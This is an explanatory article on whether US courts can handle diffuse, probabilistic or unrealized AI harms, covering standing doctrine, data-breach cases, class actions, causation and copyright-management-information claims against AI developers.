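# Can courts police AI harms that are diffuse, probabilistic or not yet realized?

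## What must a plaintiff show before a court can act on an AI harm?

In a civil lawsuit, one party, the plaintiff, asks a court to make another, the defendant, pay for a harm or stop causing it. These suits compensate people for their losses and give companies a reason to be careful, since a company that expects to pay for the damage it does will usually spend money to avoid it. AI developers now face many such suits. Authors have sued over the use of their books as training data, and families have brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot makers.

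American courts most readily handle cases in which the plaintiff can identify an injury and who caused it. A wrongful-death suit fits this description, however hard it may be to win, but for many other AI harms a plaintiff cannot identify both.

### Diffuse, probabilistic and unrealized harm

A diffuse harm falls on many people, so each person's share is small. Suppose an AI shopping assistant steers its users toward slightly overpriced products. Nobody loses more than a few dollars, though the total loss may reach millions.

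A probabilistic harm occurs at a known rate, but nobody can be sure whether it has affected or will affect a given person. If hospitals replace radiologists with an AI tool that misses slightly more tumors, some patients will be diagnosed late because of the tool. Others would have been diagnosed late anyway, and a patient with a late diagnosis usually can't tell whether the tool caused it.

An unrealized harm may happen later but has not happened to anyone yet. For example, a language model could output private medical records from its training data but has never done so.

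A single AI harm can be diffuse, probabilistic and not yet realized. If a model's training data held the records of ten million patients, for example, the threat is spread over all of them, each faces only a small chance of exposure, and no patient's records have been exposed so far.

An invented example will show where the difficulties arise. Ten million people use an AI service that manages household finances. In the three-dollar version, the service picks slightly bad deals and costs its users $3 each on average. In the rare-loss version, a flaw leaks login details, so that each user has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $300,000 to a thief. About 100 people will lose that sum. The expected harm is $30 million either way:

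- three-dollar version: 10,000,000 × $3 = $30 million
- rare-loss version: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $300,000 = $30 million

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have the same reason to fix either fault, but courts treat the two very differently.

### Standing

The plaintiff opens the case by filing a complaint. According to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses it to describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has power over the dispute and ask for a remedy. The two remedies that matter most here are damages, which are money for a loss that has already happened, and injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it, used mainly to prevent future harm.

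In federal court the plaintiff needs standing, which is the right to bring the claim. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal judges to real disputes, and the US Supreme Court restated what that requires in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The defendant must likely have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. A concrete injury is one that is real and not abstract. Physical and monetary losses qualify easily, while an intangible harm, such as damage to reputation, must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized.

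Someone who believes that a company released a reckless model, but who has lost nothing by it, does not meet the injury requirement. The requirement is meant to screen out plaintiffs who have only general legal or policy objections, according to *SCOTUS Update*, a National Law Review article on a 2024 case about the regulation of an abortion drug. Congress cannot simply waive it. The Supreme Court gave the example of a Hawaii resident who sues over polluted land in Maine. She would lack standing even if a statute gave her a right to sue and a fixed sum in damages.

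Plaintiffs must show standing separately for each claim and each remedy. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support an injunction, but risk alone does not support damages. The justices drew this line in *TransUnion* when they distinguished *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case about an injunction.

A suit over Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows how plaintiffs can have standing to seek an injunction but not damages. Five anonymous programmers accused GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of reproducing their code in breach of its licenses. In *J. Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that all five had standing to seek an injunction, because there was a substantial risk that Copilot would output their code in future. Only three had standing to seek damages. They had prompted Copilot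 with parts of their own code and alleged that it returned the rest word for word or nearly so.

In the three-dollar version of the example, a loss of $3 can support standing, because it is monetary and the Supreme Court named no minimum amount. But $3 is an average, so some users may have lost $10 and others nothing. Those who lost nothing have no standing to claim damages.

The rare-loss version depends on timing. Before the first theft, nobody has lost anything, so a claim for damages fails unless the exposure itself has already caused a separate injury. An injunction is also unlikely. At least one of the ten million users will almost certainly be harmed, since the chance that all of them escape is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, but a plaintiff has to show a threat to himself, and his own chance of loss is 0.001 percent. Once the thefts have happened, each of the roughly 100 victims has an obvious injury,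 and the difficulty is then linking it to the service.

### Federal and state courts

Article III binds only federal courts. State courts have their own rules on standing, meaning who may sue, and they hear about 90 percent of American cases by the Judicial Learning Center's count. These include most contract disputes and most torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence that lead to claims for injury, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*. Some states have looser standing rules, so the law firm BCLP thought, in its piece *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, that class actions without real-world injury might move to state courts.

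Some plaintiffs cannot choose between state and federal court. Only federal courts can hear copyright suits, which make up much of the litigation over AI training. Federal judges take a state-law dispute between residents of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, according to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists. A victim of the $300,000 theft meets that threshold, but a user who lost $3 does not, at least alone. For large class actions, the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 generally requires more than $5 million in total, and ten million claims of $3 add up to $30 million.

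### A valid claim and the motion to dismiss

A plaintiff with a real injury also needs a valid legal claim, meaning that the defendant broke a rule that gives the plaintiff a right to sue. The education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media sued Google under antitrust law over its AI search features. A federal judge dismissed both cases, as PYMNTS reported in *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). The judge accepted that the features may hurt traffic to websites but found no breach of antitrust law, according to MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

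The Copilot programmers lost claims in a similar way. They argued that the companies had been negligent in building a system trained on their code without permission. The district court held that this was in substance a copyright claim, and that federal copyright law displaces such state-law claims. So even the three programmers who had standing to seek damages could not recover them through a negligence claim.

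Defendants usually raise these points early, in a motion to dismiss. Under the federal rules, they can argue that the plaintiff lacks standing (Rule 12(b)(1)) or that the complaint states no valid claim (Rule 12(b)(6)). On a motion that attacks only the complaint, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether they make the claim plausible and not merely possible. If the judge thinks more facts could fix a defect, the judge often lets the plaintiff amend the complaint, which is how the Copilot programmers added their examples of copied code.

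A plaintiff who loses this motion loses access to discovery, the next stage of the case, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A judge may let discovery begin while the motion is pending, but dismissal ends it. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), excerpted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff with nothing but conclusions cannot "unlock the doors of discovery."

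Discovery can produce important evidence in an AI case. A group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. After discovery, they alleged in court filings that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of a pirated collection, and that an employee had admitted to removing copyright information from it (Bloomberg Law, *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say*, 2025). The filings quoted an internal memo, reproduced in part by Locus (2025), recording that the AI team had approval to use the collection after "escalation to MZ". The plaintiffs could hardly have learned any of this from outside the company.

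Judges have dismissed AI suits because plaintiffs lacked standing or gave too few specifics about the harm. Raw Story, a news site, accused OpenAI of stripping author names and copyright notices from its articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the suit because Raw Story lacked standing to seek either damages or an injunction, according to *Raw Story v. OpenAI* by the law professor Dennis Crouch. In a proposed class action over Google's Gemini assistant, users accused the company of secretly tracking their private communications. The judge dismissed the case, with permission to amend, because the users had given too few specifics about the data Google accessed or the future harms they faced, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

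This is somewhat circular, because the best evidence of which data a company accessed is usually in the company's own records. The problem is worst when the harm leaves no trace that an outsider can see. The Copilot programmers could test the product and attach the results to their complaint. Users in the three-dollar version might similarly compare the service's recommendations with better deals on the market. Victims in the rare-loss version know that they lost money, but the service has the logs that would show how the thief got in. They would have to build a plausible case without those logs, for example from a pattern of thefts among the service's users.

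### Suing as a class

Few people would hire a lawyer over a $3 loss, so the usual solution is a class action, in which one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) explains that suing over a small loss will often cost more than any one person could win, and that a class spreads this cost and makes the total claim large enough to attract a lawyer.

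A judge must first certify the class. The group has to be too large for everyone to join individually (more than 40 is generally enough), its members must share a central question, and the named plaintiffs must have typical claims and be able to represent the rest fairly. A class seeking damages must also show predominance, which means that the common questions outweigh those particular to each member. A class seeking only an injunction doesn't have to show predominance, but it must show that the defendant acted on grounds that apply to the whole class.

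In the three-dollar version, whether the service favored bad deals is a question common to all users. How much a particular user lost, if anything, depends on what that user bought and would otherwise have bought. If the judge decides that those individual questions dominate, the $30 million claim becomes ten million separate claims that nobody will bring.

Victims of the rare loss need a class action much less, because a $300,000 loss is worth suing over individually. About 100 victims would be numerous enough for a class, but the court may have to decide separately how the thief got in for each one. A damages class of all ten million users would be even harder to certify, because about 9,999,900 of them have lost no money.

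Certification also puts pressure on defendants. The Congressional Research Service reports a common worry that companies facing an enormous combined claim will settle even a weak case, and that class lawyers may bargain for their own fees ahead of their clients' recovery. A judge must therefore approve a settlement.

### Causation and the remedy

If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff must prove the facts, including causation, by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. A plausible link to the defendant was enough at the standing stage, but at trial the plaintiff needs evidence for it.

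The rare-loss version is weakest on causation, because thieves also steal passwords in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the flaw causes 100 thefts and another 200 users suffer identical thefts from other causes. If no one can tell the cases apart, the chance that the service caused any given theft is 100 in 300, or one third. No victim can show that the service more likely than not caused the theft, so the developer pays nothing for $30 million of harm. Now suppose other causes account for only 50 thefts. The chance rises to 100 in 150, or two thirds. If jurors accept that statistic as proof, all 150 victims can win, and the developer pays $45 million, 50% more than the harm it caused.

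In the three-dollar version, data on millions of purchases might prove the average overcharge quite well. Proving any one user's loss is harder.

A plaintiff who proves all this can collect compensatory damages, which cover the loss. If a defendant did wrong but caused almost no harm, the award may be nominal, perhaps $1, according to U.S. Courts; punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, are generally available only if a statute authorizes them. In the three-dollar version, a complete victory would win $30 million. If the class lawyers took a third, each of the ten million users would be left with $2, before the cost of finding and paying them. An injunction might be worth more to users if the service were still picking bad deals.

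An injunction against the rare loss is most useful before the first theft, when it could prevent all $30 million of harm. But at that point no user has lost anything, so a plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that a 1-in-100,000 risk is substantial.

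## When does a risk that has not come true count as an injury?

The Supreme Court has never said how likely a harm must be before the risk of it counts as an injury. But in four cases between 2013 and 2021, it settled what kind of proof plaintiffs need and which remedies a risk can support. The cases were about wiretapping, election speech and false entries in personal files, and federal judges now apply them to almost any claim about possible future harm.

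### Certainly impending harm

In 2008 Congress made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the same day. Their work required them to talk to people the government was likely to target, so they expected it to intercept their conversations too. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit proceed because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception.

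In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reject that standard as too weak, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending." The injury the plaintiffs feared would occur only if the government targeted their contacts, used the new law rather than another surveillance power, got approval from a special court, succeeded in the interception, and caught the plaintiffs' own conversations in the process. The justices put no probabilities on these steps, but if each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

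The majority was also reluctant to guess how independent people, such as the judges of the special court, would decide. That reluctance matters for any harm that occurs only if a stranger acts first, such as the misuse of leaked data, which requires a thief to find the data and choose to use it.

The plaintiffs also argued that the risk was already costing them money, because they had to avoid the phone and travel to meet people in person. The Supreme Court answered that plaintiffs cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The majority quoted an appeals judge's warning that anyone could otherwise get around the requirement by buying a plane ticket.

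There is some reason to read *Clapper* narrowly. The majority said the Court was especially strict about standing when plaintiffs wanted it to strike down an act of Congress or the president, and that it had often turned away challenges to intelligence gathering. A suit against a company raises neither concern, but lower courts routinely apply *Clapper* to such suits.

### Substantial risk

In a footnote in *Clapper*, the majority acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. It didn't decide whether this was a different test, because it thought the plaintiffs failed either way. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) interprets the footnote as a concession to Justice Stephen Breyer, whose dissent listed earlier cases in which plaintiffs won standing even though the harm was much less than nearly certain.

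The justices addressed the question again a year later in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group planned to accuse candidates of supporting "taxpayer-funded abortion," and an Ohio law made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false statements about a candidate. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that a future injury may suffice if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. Because any injury that meets the first test also meets the second, plaintiffs in practice only have to show a substantial risk, as SCOTUSblog pointed out.

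The facts give some idea of how likely a "substantial" risk is. Hardly anyone expected Ohio to prosecute the group, but a political opponent might well file a complaint and force it through a hearing before the state elections commission. In a recent election, someone had filed a complaint against a challenger of the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. The commission could not punish anyone, but an adverse finding could hurt the group in the middle of a campaign. The justices declined to decide whether the threat of a hearing was enough by itself. They held that it was enough when combined with the threat of prosecution, so a serious but remote harm added weight to a milder, more likely one. They limited this holding to "the circumstances of this case," and they may be more lenient when free speech is at stake.

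### Risk and the broken statute

In both of those cases the plaintiffs wanted to stop a government from doing something. In the other two, people sued companies for money under a federal credit reporting law that lets victims of willful violations recover $100 to $1,000 each without proving a loss.

Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. He said his profile wrongly described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and a comfortable income. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's violation of the statute is not automatically an injury, because some violations, such as listing the wrong zip code, harm nobody. But it added that a "risk of real harm" can be concrete enough to count as an injury, and it sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether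 Spokeo's violations had created enough of a risk. The appeals court decided in 2017 that they had.

In a footnote in *Spokeo*, the Court also explained that a harm can still be an injury when many people share it, since each victim of a mass accident is hurt personally. A thinly spread harm therefore fails to count as an injury only if each person's share isn't real or isn't likely enough.

### The people TransUnion flagged as possible terrorists

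In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from the credit agency TransUnion carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names and flagged thousands of people who happened to share a name with someone on the list.

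Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. Before trial, the two sides agreed that during a seven-month period TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them and none on the other 6,332. The jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, over $60 million in total. An appeals court cut this to about $40 million.

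In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that only part of the class had a concrete injury. The 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses did, because telling a business that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. The other 6,332 did not, because no business had seen their alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. At the appeals court's rate, the 1,853 could still collect about $9 million in total, and the other 77 percent of the class would get nothing.

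The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any moment. The majority answered that risk alone cannot support damages. It added that these plaintiffs had not proved much of a risk, since they had no evidence that any business was likely to ask for their files.

Finally, the plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of the 6,332 reports during months that the agreed figures didn't cover. The claim covered 46 months and the figures only seven, and people usually request their credit file when they are about to apply for credit. The Supreme Court called this "a serious argument" but rejected it because the inference was too weak to establish that any particular number of reports had been sent. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also have contacted the class members and asked.

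As a rough estimate, if every member had the same 22.6 percent chance of having a report sent in any seven months, about three quarters of the 6,332 would have had one sent during the other 39. That is probably too high, because all of them had asked for their files during the seven months and were most likely to be seeking credit then. But even if the chance were only a quarter as high, the figure would be more than 1,700 people, almost as many as the group that won. The majority was unwilling to infer that harm, so a large number of the losing plaintiffs had very likely suffered what the Court recognized as an injury, although nobody had shown which ones.

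### Why risk can support an injunction but not damages

The majority treated the two remedies differently because a suit for damages, unlike an injunction, can wait until the harm happens. If the harm never happens, there is nothing to compensate. The Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him for damages if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely.

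This is a good argument when victims can later prove their cases. In the rare-loss version of the finance service, compensating the 100 or so victims would cost the developer as much as paying every user $3 for the risk, so the developer has the same reason to fix the flaw under either rule. Requiring both payments would charge it twice for the same harm.

The argument is much weaker when the harm doesn't reveal who caused it. The woman in the example knows who hit her car, but someone who loses his savings two years after a leak may not know where the thief got his password. A rule that makes him wait for the loss before suing then leaves him with a claim he can't prove.

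The majority also left open the possibility that exposure to a risk causes a separate harm in the present, which could support damages. Someone who knows she is in danger may be distressed now, but the justices expressly took no position on whether such distress is enough. The 6,332 could not have relied on it, since they had no evidence that they knew about the alerts. A company that keeps a risk secret may therefore face fewer claims than one that warns people.

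### The dissents

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, would have let the whole class recover. In his view, when Congress gives a right to individuals personally, a violation has always been enough for them to sue. He also thought the new rule on damages contradicted *Spokeo*. Robins had asked for statutory damages, and the Court had told the appeals court to consider how much risk he faced, which would have made no sense if risk mattered only for injunctions.

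TransUnion had sent false alerts on nearly 25 percent of the class in seven months, and Thomas then asked what percentage would be enough risk if that was not. The majority did not give one. His 25 percent is a fair measure of how often TransUnion sent such reports, but it isn't the chance faced by the remaining 6,332 class members, who might have been people who seldom applied for credit. He also predicted that TransUnion might come to regret its victory, because the company would be unable to move claims like these out of state court.

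In a separate dissent that Breyer and Sotomayor joined, Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell a credit report. Her one difference from Thomas was that she would still require a real harm or a real risk of one, though she would defer to Congress about what creates it.

### Stolen data that nobody has misused yet

Lower courts have applied these rules mostly in data-breach cases. A breach can expose the data of millions of people at once, and usually only some of them ever lose money. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case, and the regional appeals courts have disagreed for a decade about when the risk of loss counts as an injury.

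The Seventh Circuit took a generous view of injury in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015). Hackers had exposed about 350,000 payment cards used at the department store, and thieves had already made fraudulent charges on 9,200 of them. The court also allowed customers whose cards had not yet been misused to sue, reasoning that hackers steal card data in order to use it sooner or later.

In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighboring states, ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue over a laptop that had disappeared from a veterans' hospital with the details of about 7,400 patients. Nobody had misused the data in the years since, and the thief may have wanted only the laptop.

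Two other rejections are harder to reconcile with *Remijas* because hackers targeted card data in both cases. In *SuperValu* (2017), a grocery store case, the Eighth Circuit let only one of 16 named plaintiffs continue, the one with a fraudulent charge on his card. The judges relied on a 2007 government report that found clear evidence of fraud after only four of 24 large breaches. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), a restaurant customer canceled his cards after a breach and lost time and reward points. The Eleventh Circuit treated these losses as self-inflicted, like the travel costs in *Clapper*.

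Some appeals courts now work from a list of factors. The Second Circuit set one out in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021), and the Third Circuit used a similar one in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022):

- whether someone targeted the data deliberately
- whether anyone has misused any of it, even if the victim was another person
- how sensitive it is, so that a Social Security number, which is hard to change, counts for more than a card number

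Clemens, a former employee, had a strong case on this list. A criminal gang had stolen her Social Security number and bank details and posted them on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. The factors also explain why the plaintiffs won in *Remijas* and lost in *Beck*. They explain *SuperValu* less well. That case involved a deliberate theft and at least one fraud, but the judges were less willing than other courts to infer that more fraud would follow.

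Money and time spent guarding against a risk don't help a plaintiff show injury unless the risk is substantial, but then they may decide the case. Under *Clapper*, a plaintiff can't turn a small risk into an injury by spending money to avoid it. Under *TransUnion*, even a large risk doesn't support damages unless it has also caused some present harm, though the cost of protection can be that harm. In *Clemens*, the judges had already found the risk substantial, so they accepted distress, therapy costs and time spent on precautions.

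The First Circuit, in New England, did something similar in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023). Someone had used one patient's stolen data to file a fraudulent tax return, which was plainly an injury. A second patient had suffered no fraud but had spent time guarding against it. The judges counted her lost time as an injury because the fraud against the first patient helped show that the danger was real. Federal trial judges in Massachusetts have since read the case cautiously. In 2025 one of them knew of no data-breach plaintiff in the First Circuit who had won standing without some actual misuse of the stolen data, according to the law firm Constangy's *"Cognizable damage" required for data breach claims, MA appeals court says*.

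Former employees of the restaurant chain Bojangles alleged no misuse of their data after a cyberattack. They claimed five other injuries: the threat that their data would be sold on the dark web, more spam calls, a fall in the value of their personal information, time spent on precautions, and distress. A federal trial court rejected all five, according to Covington's *Federal Court Fries Data Breach Class Action for Lack of Standing* (2025). In *TransUnion*, the justices had left open whether distress could count as an injury, but under that trial court's ruling, it doesn't help plaintiffs who can't first show a serious risk.

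### Disclosure as the injury

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this difficulty by treating the loss of privacy as the harm, because that loss has already happened and nobody needs to predict a theft. *TransUnion* makes this possible, since Kavanaugh listed the disclosure of private information among the harms that courts have traditionally recognized.

In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit held that a former employee was injured when an intruder obtained her name and Social Security number, even though she knew of no misuse. The Eleventh Circuit also found an injury in *Green-Cooper v. Brinker International* (2023), where hackers had listed restaurant customers' card details for sale on the dark web. It treated the listing as misuse, which was missing in *Tsao*. Without such a listing, plaintiffs in that region still tend to lose. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia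 dismissed a case against Bitcoin Depot because the plaintiff had alleged only a risk of identity theft, not that his own data had been leaked to criminal websites, according to Duane Morris' *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* (2026).

The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Beck*, returned to the question in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (October 2025). Hackers had obtained the driver's license numbers of nearly three million people from an insurer. Two of the named plaintiffs had found their numbers on the dark web, and the judges let them seek damages. Two others had not, and they lost entirely, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *An Update as to Standing in Data Breach Class Actions*. A license number is not especially embarrassing information, and Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that other appeals courts had refused to treat its exposure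 like a traditional invasion of privacy.

None of the four could seek an injunction. The judges thought future misuse too speculative, because a criminal would have to buy the number, combine it with other personal data, and use it before the owner renewed the license. The two successful plaintiffs could therefore seek only damages, unlike the Copilot programmers who could seek an injunction but not damages. *Webb* had a similar result for a more practical reason. Better security at the pharmacy would not protect data that had already been stolen.

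The insurer asked the Supreme Court to review *Holmes*. The parties then settled, and the justices dismissed the petition in May 2026, which left the ruling in place, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026).

Plaintiffs can treat disclosure as the injury only if an outsider has received the data, so records that stay inside the company don't qualify. In AI training cases, plaintiffs have to argue over whether data absorbed by a model is more like records kept inside a company or data posted on the dark web.

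### When the harm arrives too late

Plaintiffs who wait for the harm to occur can have trouble showing what caused it. In 2019 hackers attacked a hospital in Puerto Rico and allegedly gained access to the records of 522,493 patients. One patient later discovered somebody had opened a cellphone account in her name. In *Santos-Pagán v. Bayamon Medical Center* (June 2026) the First Circuit agreed that this was an injury, but held that she had not plausibly linked it to the attack.

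Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) identifies three gaps in her complaint. She did not say when the account was opened, and she may have discovered it more than four years after the attack. She did not allege that she had been careful with her data elsewhere. She also alleged no facts showing that the stolen records contained what a fraudster needs to open a phone account.

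A better complaint might have filled some of these gaps. The phone company should know when the account began, and a patient can describe her own habits. But the more breaches have exposed a person's data, the harder it is for her to say which one a thief used. Under *TransUnion*, people must wait until they have been harmed before they sue. The patient in Puerto Rico did so, but could no longer trace the harm to the hospital. Together, these two obstacles could let a careless company escape liability for harm it caused.

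Judges address the problem at different stages. Inside Class Actions contrasts the Puerto Rico case with one in Michigan, where a trial court found the link strong enough for standing but still dismissed the claim because the complaint did not adequately allege causation.

### Is there a numerical threshold?

No appeals court has adopted a general percentage at which a risk counts as an injury, and the figures in the leading cases don't suggest one. In *Beck*, the plaintiffs estimated that 33 percent of people affected by data breaches like theirs would become victims of identity theft. The Fourth Circuit replied that over 66 percent would then suffer no harm, so the risk fell far short of substantial. In *Remijas*, every customer could sue even though the thieves had used only 2.6 percent of the exposed cards.

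In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal regulations, held that a small risk of future illness was enough for standing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group with nearly half a million members, had challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide. This pesticide damages the ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light and so leads to more skin cancer. The court accepted that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing nonfatal skin cancer, so two to four of the group's members could be expected to get cancer because of it. The group then lost on other grounds.

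| Case | Figure before the court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Beck* (2017) | 33% of those affected would suffer identity theft, by the plaintiffs' estimate | No standing |
| *TransUnion* (2021) | 23% of the class had alerts sent out within seven months | No damages for the rest |
| *Remijas* (2015) | 2.6% of cards already used for fraud | Standing |
| *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) | 0.0005% lifetime cancer risk for each member | Standing |

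The plaintiffs with the higher figures lost, partly because the figures measure different things. The 2.6 percent in *Remijas* was fraud that had already happened, and more could follow, while the 33 percent in *Beck* was a general forecast applied to a laptop that may have gone to someone with no interest in its contents. The remedies also differed, since the environmental group wanted the court to overturn a rule rather than award damages. Judges seem to care less about the percentage than about whether a harmful process is clearly under way, so a low figure can persuade them when there is a thief with a motive or a known chemical reaction in the atmosphere.

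A percentage also depends on what the plaintiff counts. The same D.C. Circuit judges had first dismissed the environmental case after calculating the risk of death at 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year. On rehearing, they considered the lifetime risk of nonfatal cancer and got 1 in 200,000. That probability was 21,000 times higher, though neither the rule nor the science had changed. Any fixed threshold would need to specify the time period and the type of harm, and probably its severity, because a 1 percent risk of death is surely worse than a 30 percent risk of a fraudulent charge that the bank will refund.

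### Adding up small risks

The basis for the decision in *NRDC v. EPA* isn't entirely clear. The judges may have thought that a 1 in 200,000 risk of cancer was serious enough to count as an injury to each member. Or they may have relied on the members' combined risk, which made it nearly certain that at least one of them would be harmed.

The case for adding risks together is that the harm to the group is real and predictable, even if nobody can say who will suffer it. If a rule will give 1,500 people cancer, it seems strange that no one can challenge it because each person exposed is unlikely to be among them. Waiting for the cancers to appear does not help, because no patient will be able to show that the rule caused hers.

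The D.C. Circuit soon had doubts, which it raised in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007). A consumer group argued that a weak federal standard for tire-pressure monitors would cause more car accidents. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that almost any regulatory decision increases someone's risk of some harm, so the injury requirement would mean little if every small increase counted. He said the group had to show both a substantial increase in the risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. The group failed this test the following year.

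In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a case about forest management, the Supreme Court addressed more directly whether an organization can add up its members' individual risks. Breyer argued in dissent that an organization with hundreds of thousands of members who use the national forests almost certainly includes some whom the government's rules would affect. The majority refused to rely on that probability and required the organization to identify members who faced harm. *Summers* did not overrule *NRDC v. EPA*. A group can still argue that each member's risk is large enough, but it can no longer safely rely on the size of its membership.

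The concern behind this is fair. With enough members, any risk becomes nearly certain to harm someone, so a large organization could challenge a rule that a small one could not, even though each member of both faced the same danger. The drawback is that a harm can be certain to occur in a population and still be too unlikely for each person in it to count as an injury.

Users in the rare-loss version are in that position, although each user's risk is twice the cancer risk in *NRDC v. EPA*. An association of 500,000 users could expect five of its members to suffer the loss. Under *Summers*, it would still have to name a member who faces a substantial risk, and every member faces the same 1-in-100,000 risk.

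## Is it an injury to have your work or data taken for AI training?

People whose articles or photos end up in a training set usually notice nothing. They lose no money that they can point to, and the developer keeps the training set private. Whether they have a legal injury depends on what the developer did. If it copied work they own, they almost always do. Judges in the same New York courthouse disagreed about whether removing people's names from their work injures them, until an appeals court settled part of the question on December 4, 2026. If the developer used their personal data, they usually have to show what the developer read.

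### Copying

Defendants rarely challenge standing in an ordinary copyright suit, where the plaintiff claims that the defendant copied a work without permission. Standing for an intangible harm depends on the harm's history in American courts, and few intangible harms have a longer history there than copyright infringement. The Constitution gives Congress the power to protect authors, and Congress passed the first Copyright Act in 1790.

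A copy can infringe even if it never leaves the defendant's building, because copyright law gives the owner control over the making of copies. Defamation, the comparison that failed for most of the *TransUnion* class, requires that someone else read the false statement.

The big publisher suits against OpenAI are therefore mostly about other questions, above all fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a license. In November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

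Raw Story and its fellow news site AlterNet sued only over the removal of copyright details from their articles, not for infringement, as Crouch pointed out. The likely reason is that American publishers generally have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement. Raw Story publishes 40 to 60 articles a day by its own account (2026). At $65 for a standard application, registering 50 articles a day one at a time would cost almost $1.2 million a year. The office introduced a group registration for news websites in July 2024, five months after the two sites sued. Courts generally don't require registration for a claim over removed copyright details, so the two sites could still bring that claim.

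### What section 1202(b) forbids

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to fight online piracy, protects copyright management information (CMI), such as the title, author and copyright notice attached to a work. Section 1202(b)(1) forbids intentionally removing CMI without permission. Section 1202(b)(3) forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI.

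Under both rules, the defendant must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" a copyright infringement. Judge Jed Rakoff's *Opinion and Order* (2025) contrasts a reader who strips these details from a downloaded article to make it easier to read with a copywriting firm that strips them and passes the article off to clients as its own. Of the two, probably only the firm meets this condition.

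AI developers can remove copyright management information (CMI), such as bylines, automatically when they prepare web pages for training. A news page contains menus, advertisements and footers as well as the article, so developers use a program to extract the article. The Intercept, another news site that sued OpenAI, described two of these programs in its complaint. Dragnet keeps the main text and discards the rest, including copyright notices, and it can't extract the author or title. Newspaper can extract both, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose not to use that option because it wanted the results to match Dragnet's.

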